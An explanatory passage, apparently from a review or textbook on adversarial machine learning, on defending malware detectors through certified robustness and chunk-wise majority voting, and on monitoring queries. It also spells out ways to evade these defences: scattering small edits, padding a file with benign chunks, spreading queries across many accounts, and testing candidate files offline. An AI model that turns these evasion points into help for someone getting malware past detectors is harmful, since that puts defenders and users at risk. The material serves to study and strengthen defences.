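A patch on an image covers only one region, so a classifier can limit the patch's influence by judging many regions separately and taking a vote. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the raw bytes of Windows programs. The detector splits a file into chunks of *z* bytes, classifies each chunk separately and gives the file the majority label, counting a tie as malicious.

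Replacing a continuous block of *p* bytes can affect at most

Δ = ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each affected chunk may switch from malicious to benign, which narrows the margin by two votes. If *nₘ* chunks are labelled malicious and *n_b* benign, the file is certain to keep its malicious label when

*nₘ* ≥ *n_b* + 2Δ

Inserted content adds benign votes without removing malicious ones, so a margin of Δ is enough, where Δ is now the number of chunks added. For this to hold, the software first pads each section of the program to a whole number of chunks. Otherwise an insertion would shift the bytes in every later chunk.

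Suppose a file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes, 60 labelled malicious and 40 benign. The margin of 20 protects the malicious classification against replacement of any single block of up to 4,608 bytes, or insertion of 20 chunks. An earlier defence based on randomly deleting bytes had a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes, but Gibert and colleagues note that strong attacks usually change thousands of bytes. They report that voting on chunks also withstood strong insertion attacks better than defences based on random changes.

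The guarantee holds within its limit, even against attackers who know about the defence. But the number of changed bytes it allows depends on where they are. The values of Δ for separate blocks add up, and even a two-byte block can straddle two chunks. Six scattered two-byte replacements therefore exceed the example file's limit of 10 chunks, although they change only 12 bytes. Hayes's defence against image patches had a similar weakness when the altered pixels were spread out.

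Voting also fails when a file contains enough benign content. In the example, 21 added benign chunks would outvote the 60 malicious ones, and the chunks of a small payload inside a large benign program might never be a majority. Labelling a file malicious if any chunk looks malicious would prevent this but cause many false positives. If the classifier mislabelled 0.1% of benign chunks independently, this rule would mislabel 63% of benign files with 1,000 chunks.

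*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) also combines majority voting with a guarantee for changes within a fixed radius. It uses the Wilson score interval, a standard way to estimate a proportion from a sample. If 95 of 100 sampled votes are for "malicious", the 95% interval for the true share is about 89% to 98%, and a cautious defender would calculate the guarantee from the lower figure. Such a guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, whereas Gibert and colleagues count every chunk, so they need no estimate. The guarantee also doesn't cover replacements larger than the fixed radius.

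### Monitoring queries

Many attackers find an evasive input by trial and error, and their attempts can reveal them. Lowd and Meek's most efficient spammer, for example, needed tens of thousands of test messages to find good words. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of the inputs a classifier receives and looking for sequences that resemble such a search.

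A simple monitor might raise an alarm when a customer's new file differs in at most three features from more than 20 of that customer's earlier files. An attacker who tests one added feature at a time, always starting from the same malicious file, produces versions that differ from each other in two features, so the 22nd version would raise the alarm. An attacker who instead adds a different piece of benign code each time, with 20 new features in each piece, would never raise it.

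This may be one reason why monitors designed for images work less well on malware. *MalProtect* (2023) found that earlier monitors, which looked for inputs that were unusual or similar to each other, were significantly less effective on malware. Its own monitor combines several warning signs and reduced the evasion rate of query attacks by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware.

Attackers can adapt to monitoring too. Chen and colleagues introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks that disguise the sequence of attempts. Using many accounts would also make the attempts harder to link.

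Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding the exact score, since attackers can use it to tell whether each change helped. That would slow some searches, but an attacker can learn a good deal from the label alone. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, attackers who added random pieces of benign code, up to 100, until the label changed evaded non-monotonic classifiers 62.3% of the time on average.

Monitoring offers no protection when the attacker tests candidate files elsewhere. Šrndić and Laskov, for example, compared their mimicry files offline and submitted only the best version of each. An attacker who copies benign values without testing them would also submit a single file, so a monitor would have no sequence to detect.
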